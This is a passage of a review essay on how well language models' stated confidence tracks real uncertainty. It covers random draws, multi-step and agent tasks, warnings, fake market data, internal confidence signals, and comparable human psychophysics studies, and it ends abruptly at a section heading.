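Random draws are convenient for testing because the right probability is known. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten requests, such as "Flip a coin" and "Roll a six-sided die", and told them to respond only with the result. A second version of each request added a word such as "fair" or "randomly". The researchers took five samples per version and recorded the probability the model assigned to its output. The table shows three of the requests in the second version.

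| Request | True chance of any one result | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a fair coin | 50% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Roll a fair die | 16.7% | 92.4% | 59.3% |
| Pick a random card | 1.9% | 13% | 99.4% |

Both models said "heads" every time they flipped the coin and "4" every time they rolled the die. When asked to pick a card at random, DeepSeek always picked the seven of hearts. Yet in ordinary conversation, both models gave the correct odds for such cases.

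These token probabilities are a bad guide to how likely the model considers heads. The request was for one result, and "heads" is a valid one. A person who always calls heads may still know that the chance is 50%. The failure matters to anyone who uses a model as a random number generator, and to a tester who might read a token probability as a degree of belief about the coin.

Adding "fair" also shows how sensitive these figures are to wording. Most readers would assume that a die is fair, so the word should make little or no difference. But DeepSeek's probability for its roll rose from 30% to 59%, further from the correct 17%. The size of that shift is uncertain because there were only five samples per version.

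Two questions about drawing from a bag of marbles make a better matched pair, because the tester can change the chance and calculate how much the model's confidence should change. Toney-Wails and Wails describe a study by Lovering and colleagues (2025) in which a character reaches blindly into a bag with 17 red and 99 blue marbles, and the model must complete the sentence with the marble's colour. The chance of red is 17/116, or 14.7%. The models' token probabilities did not match the proportions in the text.

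Swapping the two numbers raises the chance of red to 85.3%, an increase of 3.52 in log-odds, without changing the text's length or wording. With a bag of 100 marbles, the tester can also change the chance one percentage point at a time. This would show whether a model only distinguishes "probably red" from "probably blue", or rounds every figure to the nearest five.

As with the red and blue balls, a request for stated confidence should name the claim, which here is that the marble is red. Even then, a good result is weak evidence of how a model handles chance when nobody supplies the numbers.

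### Why extra steps should lower confidence

Suppose the Tarnfield assistant has to work out a part-timer's leave. It must find the full-time allowance and then scale it down, and the answer is right only if both steps are. It gets each step right 80% of the time.

Out of 100 such questions, the assistant finds the right allowance in 80. If mistakes in the scaling are equally common whether or not the allowance is right, it also scales correctly in 80% of those 80, which is 64. The general rule is

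P(both right) = P(first right) × P(second right, given that the first is right)

When the steps are independent, the last term is the ordinary success rate of the second step, so the rule reduces to multiplying the two rates, as in 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

If we don't know how the steps are related, the success rates only set limits on the probability that the final answer is right. Each step fails on 20 of the 100 questions. If both fail on the same 20, perhaps because one confusing page causes both mistakes, the other 80 answers are right. If they fail on different questions, only 60 answers are right. So the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8.

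Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the formula for the cases in between, where *ρ* is the correlation between success on one step and success on the other:

P(both right) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two steps each have a 0.8 probability of success, the probability that both succeed is 0.64 + 0.16*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their outcomes. A correlation of 1 gives 0.80, and the lowest possible correlation here, −0.25, gives 0.60.

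Adding an independent step with an 80% success rate to a question that already had an 80% chance should therefore lower confidence by 0.81 in log-odds. But if the text doesn't state whether the steps are independent, a model that stays at 80% hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Only figures above 80% or below 60% are definitely wrong. As with the two witnesses, a fair test has to specify how the parts are related.

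The limits become almost useless for long tasks. If each of twenty independent steps succeeds 95% of the time, all twenty succeed about 36% of the time. If the steps might not be independent, the probability that all twenty succeed could be anything from 0 to 95%.

### Testing linked questions

Matta and colleagues used two-step questions to test whether a model's confidence figures are consistent with one another as probabilities. A two-step question might ask where the director of a certain film was born. The easier version names the director and asks only for the birthplace. The researchers reasoned that anyone who can answer the full question can also answer the easier one, so a model's confidence should never be higher on the full question than on the easier one.

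One study drew 16 samples per question from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters and measured its confidence as the share of samples that gave the most common answer. On 31% of the questions, confidence was higher for the full two-step question than for the easier one. The product of the confidence for the two separate steps differed from the confidence for the full question by 26 percentage points on average.

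The model's stated confidence was nearly always close to 100%, which could explain why it seemed far more coherent. It broke the first rule on only 4.9% of questions, and the product differed from the whole by 6 points on average. But figures near 100% do well on both tests even if the model hasn't weighed the steps, because 100% × 100% is 100%.

Another of their tests was harder to pass that way. They collected the different answers the model gave to the same factual question, asked separately for its confidence in each, and added up the figures. Only one answer can be right, so the total should be 100%. For stated confidence, the total differed from 100% by an average of about 505 percentage points. An error that large occurs when a model gives nearly 100% confidence to each of about six contradictory answers.

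The 31% is harder to interpret. Matta and colleagues point out that a broken rule can mean either that the model's beliefs are inconsistent or that the share of samples does not reflect them. They argue that in either case the figures are unfit for decisions that need real probabilities. This is a fair warning to users of answer agreement, but it leaves open whether the model's beliefs are inconsistent.

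Sampling noise could also produce many of these cases. If a model's most common answer has a true share of 80% for both questions, and each question is sampled 16 times, the full question will show a higher share by chance about 41% of the time. The researchers found that larger samples did not make inconsistencies disappear, but they checked this on rewordings of the same question, not on these linked pairs. They also describe the falls in confidence as often substantial, and noise is a poor explanation for large falls.

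The rule can also fail when the model has the first step wrong. A model asked where the film's director was born might answer "Paris" with 90% confidence because it is 90% sure the director is a woman it knows was born there. If the easier question then names the real director, someone else whose birthplace the model can only guess, its confidence might fall to 40%. This drop is rational, because the name showed the model that its earlier belief was wrong. The rule holds when the model already has the first step right, so a tester should apply it only to those questions.

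In smaller samples from five other models, the rate of broken rules ranged from 14% to 40%, with margins of error of roughly 13 to 18 points. Written reasoning seems to help with the multiplication test. When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the request given to an older Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the average gap between the product and the whole fell from 24 to 14 points.

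### From single steps to an agent's whole run

An agent that edits code or fills in forms may take dozens of steps, and the user mainly wants to know whether the whole run succeeded. Lin and colleagues use a coin example to show that multiplying the steps' confidence figures can give the wrong probability that the run succeeded, even when each figure is perfectly calibrated.

If an agent's two steps both succeed when a coin lands heads and both fail when it lands tails, each step succeeds half the time, so 50% confidence in each is calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives 25%, but the run succeeds 50% of the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, 50% confidence is still calibrated for each step and the product is still 25%, but the run can never succeed.

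The multiplication is exact if each figure is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Figures that are calibrated for each step separately may not meet this condition. The calculation also assumes that one failed step ruins the run, but many agents can notice a mistake and try again.

In practice, success on one step probably makes success on the next more likely. Lin and colleagues found this with two models in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks in which each action depends on the results of earlier ones. In runs of more than a few steps, multiplying the success rates of the individual steps underestimated how often the whole run succeeded. The link was much weaker in chains of ordinary questions, where it appeared in only one of four conditions.

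If successes at different steps tend to occur together, multiplying accurate confidence figures for the steps underestimates the agent's overall reliability. So when the product of an agent's own figures is much too high, this dependence cannot explain the error, and the figures for the steps must be too high.

Across four models and runs of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend measuring calibration separately at fixed points along the run.

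King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, tried to improve confidence estimates by breaking the judgement into parts. They had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 carry out software repairs, office tasks and other long jobs. A separate model, rather than the agent itself, then read the record of each run and estimated the probability that it had succeeded.

In the simplest version, the reader gave one figure for the whole run. In the full method, it split "the agent completed the task" into smaller claims, such as "the reported bug is fixed" and "the change introduced no new faults". It attached evidence from the record to each claim, judged each claim in a separate request and multiplied the results. The table gives the calibration error with Qwen3.8-27B as the reader, and the AUROC for separating successful runs from failed ones.

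| Task | Runs that succeeded | Calibration error, one figure | Calibration error, multiplied claims | AUROC, one figure | AUROC, multiplied claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | 73% | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Office tasks | 39% | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Other long jobs | 49% | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A single confidence figure was far too high for the office tasks and the other long jobs. Telling the reader to think in terms of smaller claims first barely helped, and the reader still gave most runs more than 90%. Writing out the claims and evidence before asking for one figure didn't help much either. On separate development data, the calibration error was 0.38 with the instruction alone, 0.35 with the written claims, and 0.10 when the reader judged each claim separately and multiplied the resulting probabilities.

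Multiplication made the level of confidence much more accurate, but confidence scores did not separate good runs from bad ones any better. On the software repairs, they did so less well. This suggests that part of the gain is mechanical, because the original estimates were too high and multiplying figures below 100% always gives a lower result. The product rule also treats the claims as independent, which King and colleagues acknowledge is only an approximation. If the claims tend to be true or false together, assuming independence lowers the result further and may cancel some of the reader's overconfidence.

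Splitting one claim into two finer ones could serve as a control to show how much of the gain is mechanical. The split doesn't make the run any less likely to have succeeded, so the overall estimate should stay the same. But if the reader gives 95% to almost any claim and these probabilities are multiplied, the same run gets 77% when split into five claims and 60% when split into ten.

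## Telling a response to uncertainty from a habit of expression

Multiplying a model's confidence figures for smaller claims lowers its overall confidence whether or not the model has detected a problem. Stated confidence can also change, or stay the same, for other reasons unrelated to the uncertainty in the case. A tester who finds a difference in confidence between two matched cases has to rule out these explanations before attributing the difference to the evidence.

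### Five rival explanations

The table lists five habits of expression that can be mistaken for a response to uncertainty or can hide one, along with a control that should expose each habit. The examples come from the Tarnfield assistant and the two-box problem.

| Rival explanation | What the model does | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A default high number | It reports about 95% for nearly everything. | Ask for the probability that the object is *not* in the red box. A default gives 95% again. |
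| Cautionary words | It lowers its confidence when the text sounds doubtful. | Add "some pages may be missing" when the page with the answer is there. |
| Authoritative appearance | It becomes more confident when the text looks professional. | Keep the layout and fill it with figures that have no bearing on the question. |
| Obedience to instructions | It sounds as sure or as careful as the request suggests. | Keep the case and change only the instructions. |
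| A general level of confidence | It reports higher or lower figures than other models on everything. | Compare the model with itself, then check whether other models' confidence predicts its mistakes just as well. |

A general level of confidence is the easiest to remove, because subtracting one log-odds figure from another cancels a constant excess. For most of the others, the tester needs the control and the intended change in the same experiment. Suppose the Tarnfield assistant gives these figures for "24 days":

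| | No warning | "Some pages may be missing" |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook states the allowance | 95% | 80% |
| Handbook line replaced | 93% | 78% |

The full grid shows that the warning accounts for 15 of the 17 points in the fall from 95% to 78%. A tester who compares only those two figures may attribute the whole fall to the missing fact. This mistake is easy to make because a tester who removes a fact often feels obliged to warn the model that something may be missing.

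### Warnings that change nothing

*When Confidence Fails* directly tests the effect of cautionary wording by giving five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, with either no warning or one of three. The mildest warning was a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The strongest was a statement that the information might not support a fully certain diagnosis, with an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain. The case and the answer options stayed the same.

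In a separate test, the researchers replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The first three numeric columns give average stated confidence.

| Model | No warning | Strongest warning | Right option removed | Chose "insufficient information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 79.8% | 69.1% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% | 89.5% | 86.3% | 38.2% |
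| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 36.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 90.8% | 89.5% | 96% to 97% | 15.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.7% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 23.8% |

The warnings did not change the case itself, and accuracy changed by less than three points between no warning and the strongest one. A warning does carry a little information if the reader trusts whoever wrote it, but the model also had the case itself. The researchers count the steady confidence under warnings as a failure to take in uncertainty, but for a control change it is mostly a good result, because it counts against the idea that these models lower their confidence figures whenever a text sounds doubtful.

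Removing the right option is a real change, since every medical answer left on the list is wrong. It lowered GPT-5's confidence by 12 points, about ten times as much as the warning did. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's confidence by 3 points, less than the 4-point drop from the warning, which made no real change. The two small open models became more confident when the right option was removed.

Two features of the design make these falls hard to judge. The averages include cases in which the model chose "insufficient information", when high confidence is appropriate. That replacement option is also not quite accurate, because the case still contains everything a doctor would need for a diagnosis and only the list of answers is incomplete. A model that identified the condition could reasonably be less confident in calling the information insufficient, so "none of these" would have been a fairer option.

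GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o on abstention, choosing the safe option half as often, but only 23% of its wrong choices came with confidence above 80%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o. A test that recorded only abstentions would have missed this difference in confidence, which is the study's clearest evidence of a response to uncertainty.

### Invented market data

Professional-looking evidence had a much larger effect than warnings, though on a different kind of output. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models whether the price of a share or cryptocurrency would be higher a few weeks later, which is close to a coin toss. A model could give its best probability, search the web, or decline because nobody can know. Aggarwal counts any answer with a probability as a commitment.

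The models saw a panel of market data in one of four versions. The short version had a price, a recent change and two indicators. The full version added several technical indicators and a label for the state of the market. Aggarwal made two false versions by replacing figures with the same asset's figures from another date, first for the indicators only and then for everything except the asset's name. The substituted figures were consistent with each other, so a model could not detect the swap.

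| Panel | Commitment, all 12 models | Commitment, three Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Short, real figures | 24.5% | 1.4% |
| Full, real figures | 37.6% | 40.3% |
| Full, false indicators | 38.3% | 51.4% |
| Full, every figure false | 36.8% | 40.3% |

A wholly false panel raised the models' commitment almost as much as a real one. Even the real panel should hardly have raised it, since past prices are a poor guide to whether the price will rise. The result with false panels rules out the explanation that the models had detected a faint but genuine signal in the data.

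Few of the models behaved like the average. Four never committed, although the software could not read most of the output from one of them. Three committed nearly every time, whatever the panel. The three Claude models account for most of the rise.

The models responded to which asset the data described, not to layout alone. In a related run on 40 cases, commitment rose from 6.5% with a bare question to 54.0% with a full panel, but it was only 3.5% when the panel belonged to a different asset. The models also answered questions that the panel could settle, such as whether an indicator was above a given value, with almost perfect accuracy. But they often committed to an answer when data of this kind could not settle the question.

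This is much weaker evidence about stated confidence. In the same run of 40 cases, the stated probability was on average 4.7 points away from 50% with the bare question and 7.7 points away with the full panel. If Aggarwal had counted only answers at least 15 points away from 50%, commitment with the full panel would have been 7.5% instead of 54.0%. Most of the committed answers were around 55%, which is nearly right for a coin toss. The panel changed how often the models committed to an answer far more than it changed the probabilities they gave. Those probabilities had no value as forecasts, since a constant 50% would have had a lower (better) Brier score, 0.250 against 0.281.

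Aggarwal also tested an instruction to decide, before acting, whether the question was knowable. This lowered commitment on the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. A placebo of the same length, which told the model to be thorough and diligent, lowered it only to 47.6%, so obedience to any serious-sounding instruction can't explain the effect. The models could judge that the question was unanswerable, but often didn't use that judgment until instructed to.

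*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) reports a similar gap in nine models. The models were generally right more often when they stated higher confidence, but they did not reliably reason longer when their confidence was low. Several open models instead reasoned longer when they were more confident.

### Instructions and famous names

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) examines models' confidence when a document contradicts what they learned in training. The experiment paired each of 200 factual questions, half about famous subjects and half about obscure ones, with a document that gave a plausible wrong answer. Eight model variants rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

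There were three kinds of instructions. In the first, the user claimed to have found a source and asked the model to think step by step. In the second, the model was told to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. In the third, it was told to answer from the document alone.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered a question about Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. It partly accepted "politician" under the first kind of instruction and rejected it under the second, but rated its confidence at 4 both times.

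In six of the eight variants, lower confidence was weakly associated with following the false document (correlations of −0.16 to −0.23). For the two variants of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was close to zero. Jeripity Venkata concludes that Claude's ratings follow the framing of the instructions rather than the model's knowledge.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. On obscure subjects, without the document-only instruction, Claude's correlation was a strong −0.59. It disappears when the analysis pools all the conditions, including the one in which the model must follow the document and a high rating means confidence in the document. But pooling also shrinks GPT-4o's correlation, from −0.73 to −0.23. It weakened the correlation by 0.57 for Claude and 0.50 for GPT-4o, which makes Claude look much less unusual.

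The conditions also differ in more than the instruction. A warning that the document may contain errors is information about the source, and a sensible reader should trust the document less after reading the warning. A better control would describe the document in the same words in every condition and change only what the model has to do with it.

This experiment shows a different habit more clearly, which is that the models tended to rate their confidence 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. Among the obscure subjects, whether a model already knew the particular fact explained only about 2% of the variation in its ratings. For GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama, a subject's fame predicted confidence better than the model's knowledge did. A model with this habit resembles the imaginary one that gives 90% on easy topics and 50% on hard ones, and its confidence would not respond to a missing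 document.

Instructions affect abstention much more than they seem to affect stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions and got 63.7% right. The researchers then offered an option to abstain, warned that some questions might have no right answer, and advised the model to play it safe. Every question had a right answer, but GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them.

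The model answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, so its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The experiment introduced the warning and the new option together, so it can't separate their effects. When the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain below a stated level of confidence and varied that level, the instructed level and the model's own confidence had about equal influence on whether it abstained. Abstention therefore reflects both the model's confidence and its obedience to instructions.

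### A shared sense of difficulty

Models also differ in how confident they are overall. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared the yes or no replies with how the models did.

They used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many measurements. Their version assumes that a model answers yes when its hidden level of confidence passes its own cutoff. Two models may rank questions identically by difficulty, yet one answers yes to 90% of them and the other to 40%. The method treats these models as agreeing fully but having different cutoffs.

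On general-knowledge questions, one shared factor accounted for about 55% of the variation in confidence. The models largely treated the same questions as hard and differed mainly in their confidence cutoffs. These cutoffs typically had a correlation of 0.5 between benchmarks, and the Gemini models were consistently the most confident. The method's assumptions failed on the mathematics and programming questions, so it can't distinguish a response to uncertainty from a habit of expression there.

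The shared factor was a poor guide to performance on the questions that matter most, those where models disagreed about both the answer and their confidence. Its correlation with the main factor in performance was 0.23 on those questions, compared with 0.59 across all the general-knowledge questions.

Moran and Whiting also tested for self-knowledge directly. They compared pairs of models on questions that one model claimed it could answer and the other did not, and checked whether the confident model did better. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. It was 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on olympiad mathematics, and it fell close to 0 for models of similar accuracy.

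One set of mathematics problems was an exception, with a score of 0.072, but on those problems the models trained to reason often solved the problem when asked whether they could. They were then reporting the outcome of an attempt, which is useful to a user but isn't the self-knowledge the researchers were looking for.

Moran and Whiting found that the average reply of all the models in their study usually predicted a model's success as well as that model's own replies did. They asked Claude 3 Haiku 20 times whether it could answer each general-knowledge question. Its share of yes replies predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the average reply of all the models. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.73 and 0.75.

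None of this shows that models are unresponsive to changes in uncertainty. When Ann's reliability drops from 90% to 70%, every reasoner should become less confident by the same amount, so models could respond correctly using a shared sense of difficulty, without self-knowledge. That shared sense would fail when models differ in what they know. If one model has memorised a fact and another hasn't, removing the page that states it should lower only the second model's confidence. If both models relied on how hard the question looks, both would become less confident.

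The yes or no format can also hide movement, just as a choice between answering and abstaining can.

### Confidence that ignores the answer

A model's stated confidence in an answer ought to depend on the answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* cites *ADVICE* (Seo, Lim and Kim, 2026) as behavioural evidence that stated confidence is largely independent of the answer. Its own experiments on two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, are consistent with this. The researchers took questions that a model had got wrong and replaced its answer with the right one, leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. Confidence sometimes rose, sometimes hardly changed, and sometimes fell sharply.

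Some of this is reasonable, because a model with high confidence in a wrong answer should have less confidence in the right one. But further substitutions suggested that the parts of the model that inflate confidence respond to the presence of a committed answer, largely regardless of whether it is correct.

A confidence figure that doesn't depend on the answer may come from training text about confidence. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tested this on open models with public training data in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*. For each confidence report, they found ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for confidence. They then estimated which texts influenced the report more by comparing how training on each text would change the model's parameters with how training on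 the report would change them.

The score is the number of comparisons that the question-related texts win, divided by the number that the confidence-related texts win. It was 0.78 for OLMo2-13B, 1.42 for OLMo2-7B and 1.16 for OLMo-7B. Leaving out ties, the question-related texts won about 44%, 59% and 54% of the comparisons. So the generic confidence-related texts won more often in only one of the three models, and by a small margin.

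The paper acknowledges that the method finds texts by matching words, so it can miss a relevant text that uses different ones, and that its estimates of influence are noisy. Influence from a training text that discusses confidence is also not necessarily a bad sign, because the text might teach a model when to be confident.

### A signal formed just after the answer

Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can check whether the confidence it states draws on anything specific to the case. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly using Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, on trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a request to rate its confidence.

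The researchers focused on the model's internal state at the line break immediately after the answer. The model reads from left to right, so its state there can't depend on a later request to report its confidence. Any signal of confidence at that point must have formed without that request.

One method was activation steering. The researchers calculated the difference between the model's typical high-confidence and low-confidence internal states, then added or subtracted it at the line break. The model's stated confidence rose or fell accordingly. Steering also worked just before the model gave its rating, but in later layers (30 to 35, rather than 21 to 25). It had no effect at the token just after the line break.

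They also moved the line-break state from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, and the rating dropped even though the text of the question and answer stayed the same. Moving the state between two high-confidence questions had no comparable effect, so the state carried information about confidence and not just the content of another answer.

Finally, they cut connections in the model to find how information reaches the confidence rating. With a short request for a number, blocking the rating position from reading the line break changed up to about 21% of ratings. Blocking it from reading the question and answer directly changed about 10%, no more than in a control. The rating therefore seems to come from a stored assessment rather than a fresh look at the answer. The effects were partial, so the line break is probably one of several routes.

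The stored signal also contains information beyond the token probabilities. The model's state at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10%. The researchers found a similar signal in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model, although in Magistral the information was also spread through its written reasoning.

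These results are hard to explain by a habit of expression alone. A model that produced 95% only as a matter of style would not use an assessment of each answer, so changing that assessment would not change its rating.

### Changing the signal changes the decision

The abstention study applied the same steering method to Gemma 3 27B's decision whether to answer. Without steering, the model abstained on 28.2% of 500 questions. Steering it towards low confidence raised abstention to 66.5%, and steering it towards high confidence lowered abstention to 7.0%. A statistical breakdown attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence between answering and abstaining, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

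Steering the model towards high confidence greatly increased the number of questions it answered but lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 59.2% to 53.7%. By these figures, the additional answers were right about 51% of the time. If the model's confidence had separated right answers well from wrong ones, the answers it withheld before steering would have been much less accurate than that. Its confidence was therefore a rather weak indicator of correctness, even though it strongly affected whether the model answered.

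Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models in that study, although it separated right from wrong answers less well than calibrated token probabilities did. This fits Kumaran's finding that ratings predict whether a model will stand by an answer better than they predict whether the answer is right. A confidence rating can therefore come from a real internal state and still mostly reflect the model's readiness to stand by its answer.

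### Parts that inflate the number

*Wired for Overconfidence* looks for the mechanism that makes a model's stated confidence too high. The paper measured how strongly a model leaned towards high numbers such as 90 over low ones such as 10 just before the model reported its confidence. It then traced which internal connections contributed to that lean when the model was confidently wrong.

In each model, a set of 3,000 connections, out of more than half a million, reproduced at least 70% of the effect, and removing it eliminated 74% to 79%. Most of each model's ten most important components were also the same across different sets of questions. One would expect this stability from a habit, since a response to the evidence in each case should depend more on the task.

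Weakening the components brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy. On one set of questions, calibration error fell from 0.49 to 0.11 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.57 to 0.02 for Llama-3.2-3B. But a model can also have a low calibration error if it gives the same confidence for every answer, and Llama's results hint at this. When the researchers raised the correction slightly from a moderate strength, Llama's calibration error fell from 0.063 to 0.020, but its Brier score worsened from 0.146 to 0.161. This means its confidence differed less between good and bad answers.

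### An informative signal behind a habitual report

The internal and behavioral evidence seem to conflict. Models have an internal signal about the particular answer, and their stated confidence draws on it. Yet that stated confidence is often near the top of the scale, depends more on how famous a subject is than on what the model knows about it, and can rise when the correct option is removed.

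A model can assess uncertainty reasonably and still report its assessment through a habit. Suppose its internal signal responds fully when Ann's reliability falls from 90% to 70%, a change of −1.35 in log-odds. The model usually reports 95%, and because of its reporting habit, only 30% of the change reaches its report. The reported log-odds then fall from 2.94 to 2.54, which is about 93%. If the model also rounds to the nearest five, it reports 95% both times, and the user sees no change despite the full internal response.

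In the clinical study, LLaMA-3-8B's stated confidence may have left out information available inside the model. When the correct option was removed, its stated confidence averaged about 97%, but the internal probability of its chosen option averaged 28%, barely above the 25% of an even spread over four options. Moran and Whiting found that models' written reasoning also contains information that their confidence judgments don't use. On three of six benchmarks, a simple statistical model that counted features such as "maybe" and "wait" in the reasoning behind a confidence judgment predicted success better than the judgment itself. For Gemini Flash on legal questions, the AUROC was 0.79 for the word counts and 0.47 for the model's own judgment.

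So both hypotheses may be partly right. In small and medium-sized open models, stated confidence most likely starts from a real assessment of the answer, which a fairly stable upward bias then distorts. Outsiders can study only the behaviour of the largest commercial models, and GPT-5's 12-point fall suggests that habit influences them less.

### Why fixed questions are not enough

Showing that an informative signal drives a model's confidence report doesn't establish that the report responds to changes in uncertainty. In a car's fuel gauge, a float in the tank controls a needle on the dashboard. Lifting the float by hand and watching the needle rise proves that the two are connected, but not that the float drops when the tank empties, because it could be stuck.

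Kumaran and colleagues kept the question and answer fixed and altered the model's internal state, and the abstention study did the same with its multiple-choice questions. *Wired for Overconfidence* changed the answer in the text. None of these steering and swapping experiments changed the evidence, for example by removing a document or making a witness less reliable. They therefore test whether the model's internal signal affects the confidence it reports, but not whether that signal responds to changes in the case.

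Comparing different questions can't fill this gap. Suppose the signal at the line break reflects how familiar the subject is. Models are more accurate on famous subjects, so the signal would be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and it would look informative in all of these analyses. But if the tester removed the only page that states Tarnfield's leave allowance, the signal wouldn't change, because the company would be just as familiar as before.

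Most of the internal tests also stop the model from reasoning before it gives its rating. A model that reasons first may notice the missing page and write that down, which would change its confidence in a way these experiments don't test.

The box-story study comes closest to testing both links, because it varied a premise and also examined the features that carried uncertainty. In Li and colleagues' case of the newborn with a bowel disorder, the first link was the weak one, because the model's internal confidence was almost as high before the decisive biopsy as after it. An accurate report of that confidence would still have misled the doctor.

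## How people respond to the same changes

Psychologists studied how changes in evidence affect people's confidence long before language models existed. Many of their experiments use pictures shown for a fraction of a second, because an experimenter can make a picture harder to judge in small steps and in more than one way.

### Weak evidence and variable evidence

In *The Impact of Evidence Reliability on Sensitivity and Bias in Decision Confidence*, Boldt, de Gardelle and Yeung (2017) showed 20 people eight coloured shapes for 160 milliseconds and asked whether the average colour was closer to red or to blue. The experiment had four conditions, which combined two levels of evidence strength with two levels of variability. The evidence was weaker when the average was close to the purple between red and blue than when it was clearly red or blue, and more variable when the shapes' colours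 were very mixed than when they were nearly the same.

During training, the researchers adjusted the colours for each person until two of the conditions were about equally hard. One had strong but variable evidence, and the other had weak but uniform evidence. Each person then judged 1,024 arrays and rated every answer on a six-step scale from "certainly wrong" to "certainly correct".

People made fewer errors on the strong but variable arrays (11.9%) than on the weak but uniform ones (14.9%). Yet they were less confident about the variable arrays, whether their answers were right or wrong. Across all four conditions, variability had a larger effect on confidence than strength did, with standardised weights of −0.31 and 0.19.

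Discrimination, measured by the area under the curve, got worse when the evidence was weaker or more variable, but it didn't differ reliably between the two matched conditions. A study that measured only discrimination would therefore have missed the difference in confidence.

Boldt and colleagues also compared the level of confidence with accuracy. In the same session, the same people lowered their confidence by about as much as the loss of accuracy justified when the colours became more mixed, but by too little when the average colour moved towards purple. Participants rated their confidence on a scale labelled with words instead of probabilities, so the study can show that they were more overconfident in one condition than in the other, but not by how many points.

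People also differ from one another. De Gardelle and Mamassian (2015), in *Weighting Mean and Variability during Confidence Judgments*, asked 15 people to judge the direction of moving dots. The directions varied a little (a standard deviation of 5°) or a lot (25°), and the researchers adjusted the average direction to keep accuracy equal. People made two judgments and then chose the one they thought was more likely to be right, instead of rating their confidence in each answer.

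On average, people had no preference between the two conditions, because opposite individual biases cancelled out. Many people did have a preference. Some tended to trust the judgments with low variability, and others the ones with a strong average direction. These preferences were still there a week later, with a correlation of 0.69 between the two sessions (0.53 without the most extreme person).

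### Noise in seeing and noise in combining

Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, argue that people allow for one kind of error in their own judgments but overlook another. Their participants saw eight striped patches and judged whether the average tilt was clockwise or anticlockwise from horizontal. Making the patches faint, and so hard to see, cut accuracy by about 12% compared with clear, uniform patches. Setting clear patches at very different angles, which made them hard to average, cut accuracy by about the same amount.

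In one experiment, 20 people stated the probability that each answer was right, under a payment rule that rewards honest probabilities. Their confidence fell when the patches were faint. It fell less when the angles varied, and they were clearly overconfident. Even that slight drop happened only because they took longer to answer and treated slowness as a sign of difficulty.

Another experiment let 18 people skip a judgment in return for a 75% chance of being marked correct, so skipping was the better choice whenever they thought they were less than 75% likely to be right. They skipped less often with varied angles than with faint patches, although they made about the same number of errors on both.

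On some trials, a letter on the screen also showed which answer had a 75% chance of being right. People should rely more on this hint when they can judge the picture less reliably. They did so when the patches were faint, but when the angles varied, they relied on it less than they did with clear, uniform patches.

The researchers conclude that people are unaware of the noise their own minds add when they combine evidence. A mathematical model that follows Bayes' rule but leaves out this noise fitted the data much better than one that includes it. People misused the hint even when they noticed that the angles varied: in a further experiment, they classified the variability correctly 76% of the time, and the misuse was just as clear on those trials. Feedback after every answer didn't eliminate the misuse either.

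This is hard to reconcile with the colour experiment, where variability lowered confidence by about the right amount. The results differ partly because the colour experiment compared variability with weak colours, while the other study compared it with faint patches. But one study also found that variability lowers confidence beyond its effect on speed and accuracy, while the other found no such effect after accounting for response time. How people respond to variable evidence seems to depend on the material.

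### A counter-explanation from neural networks

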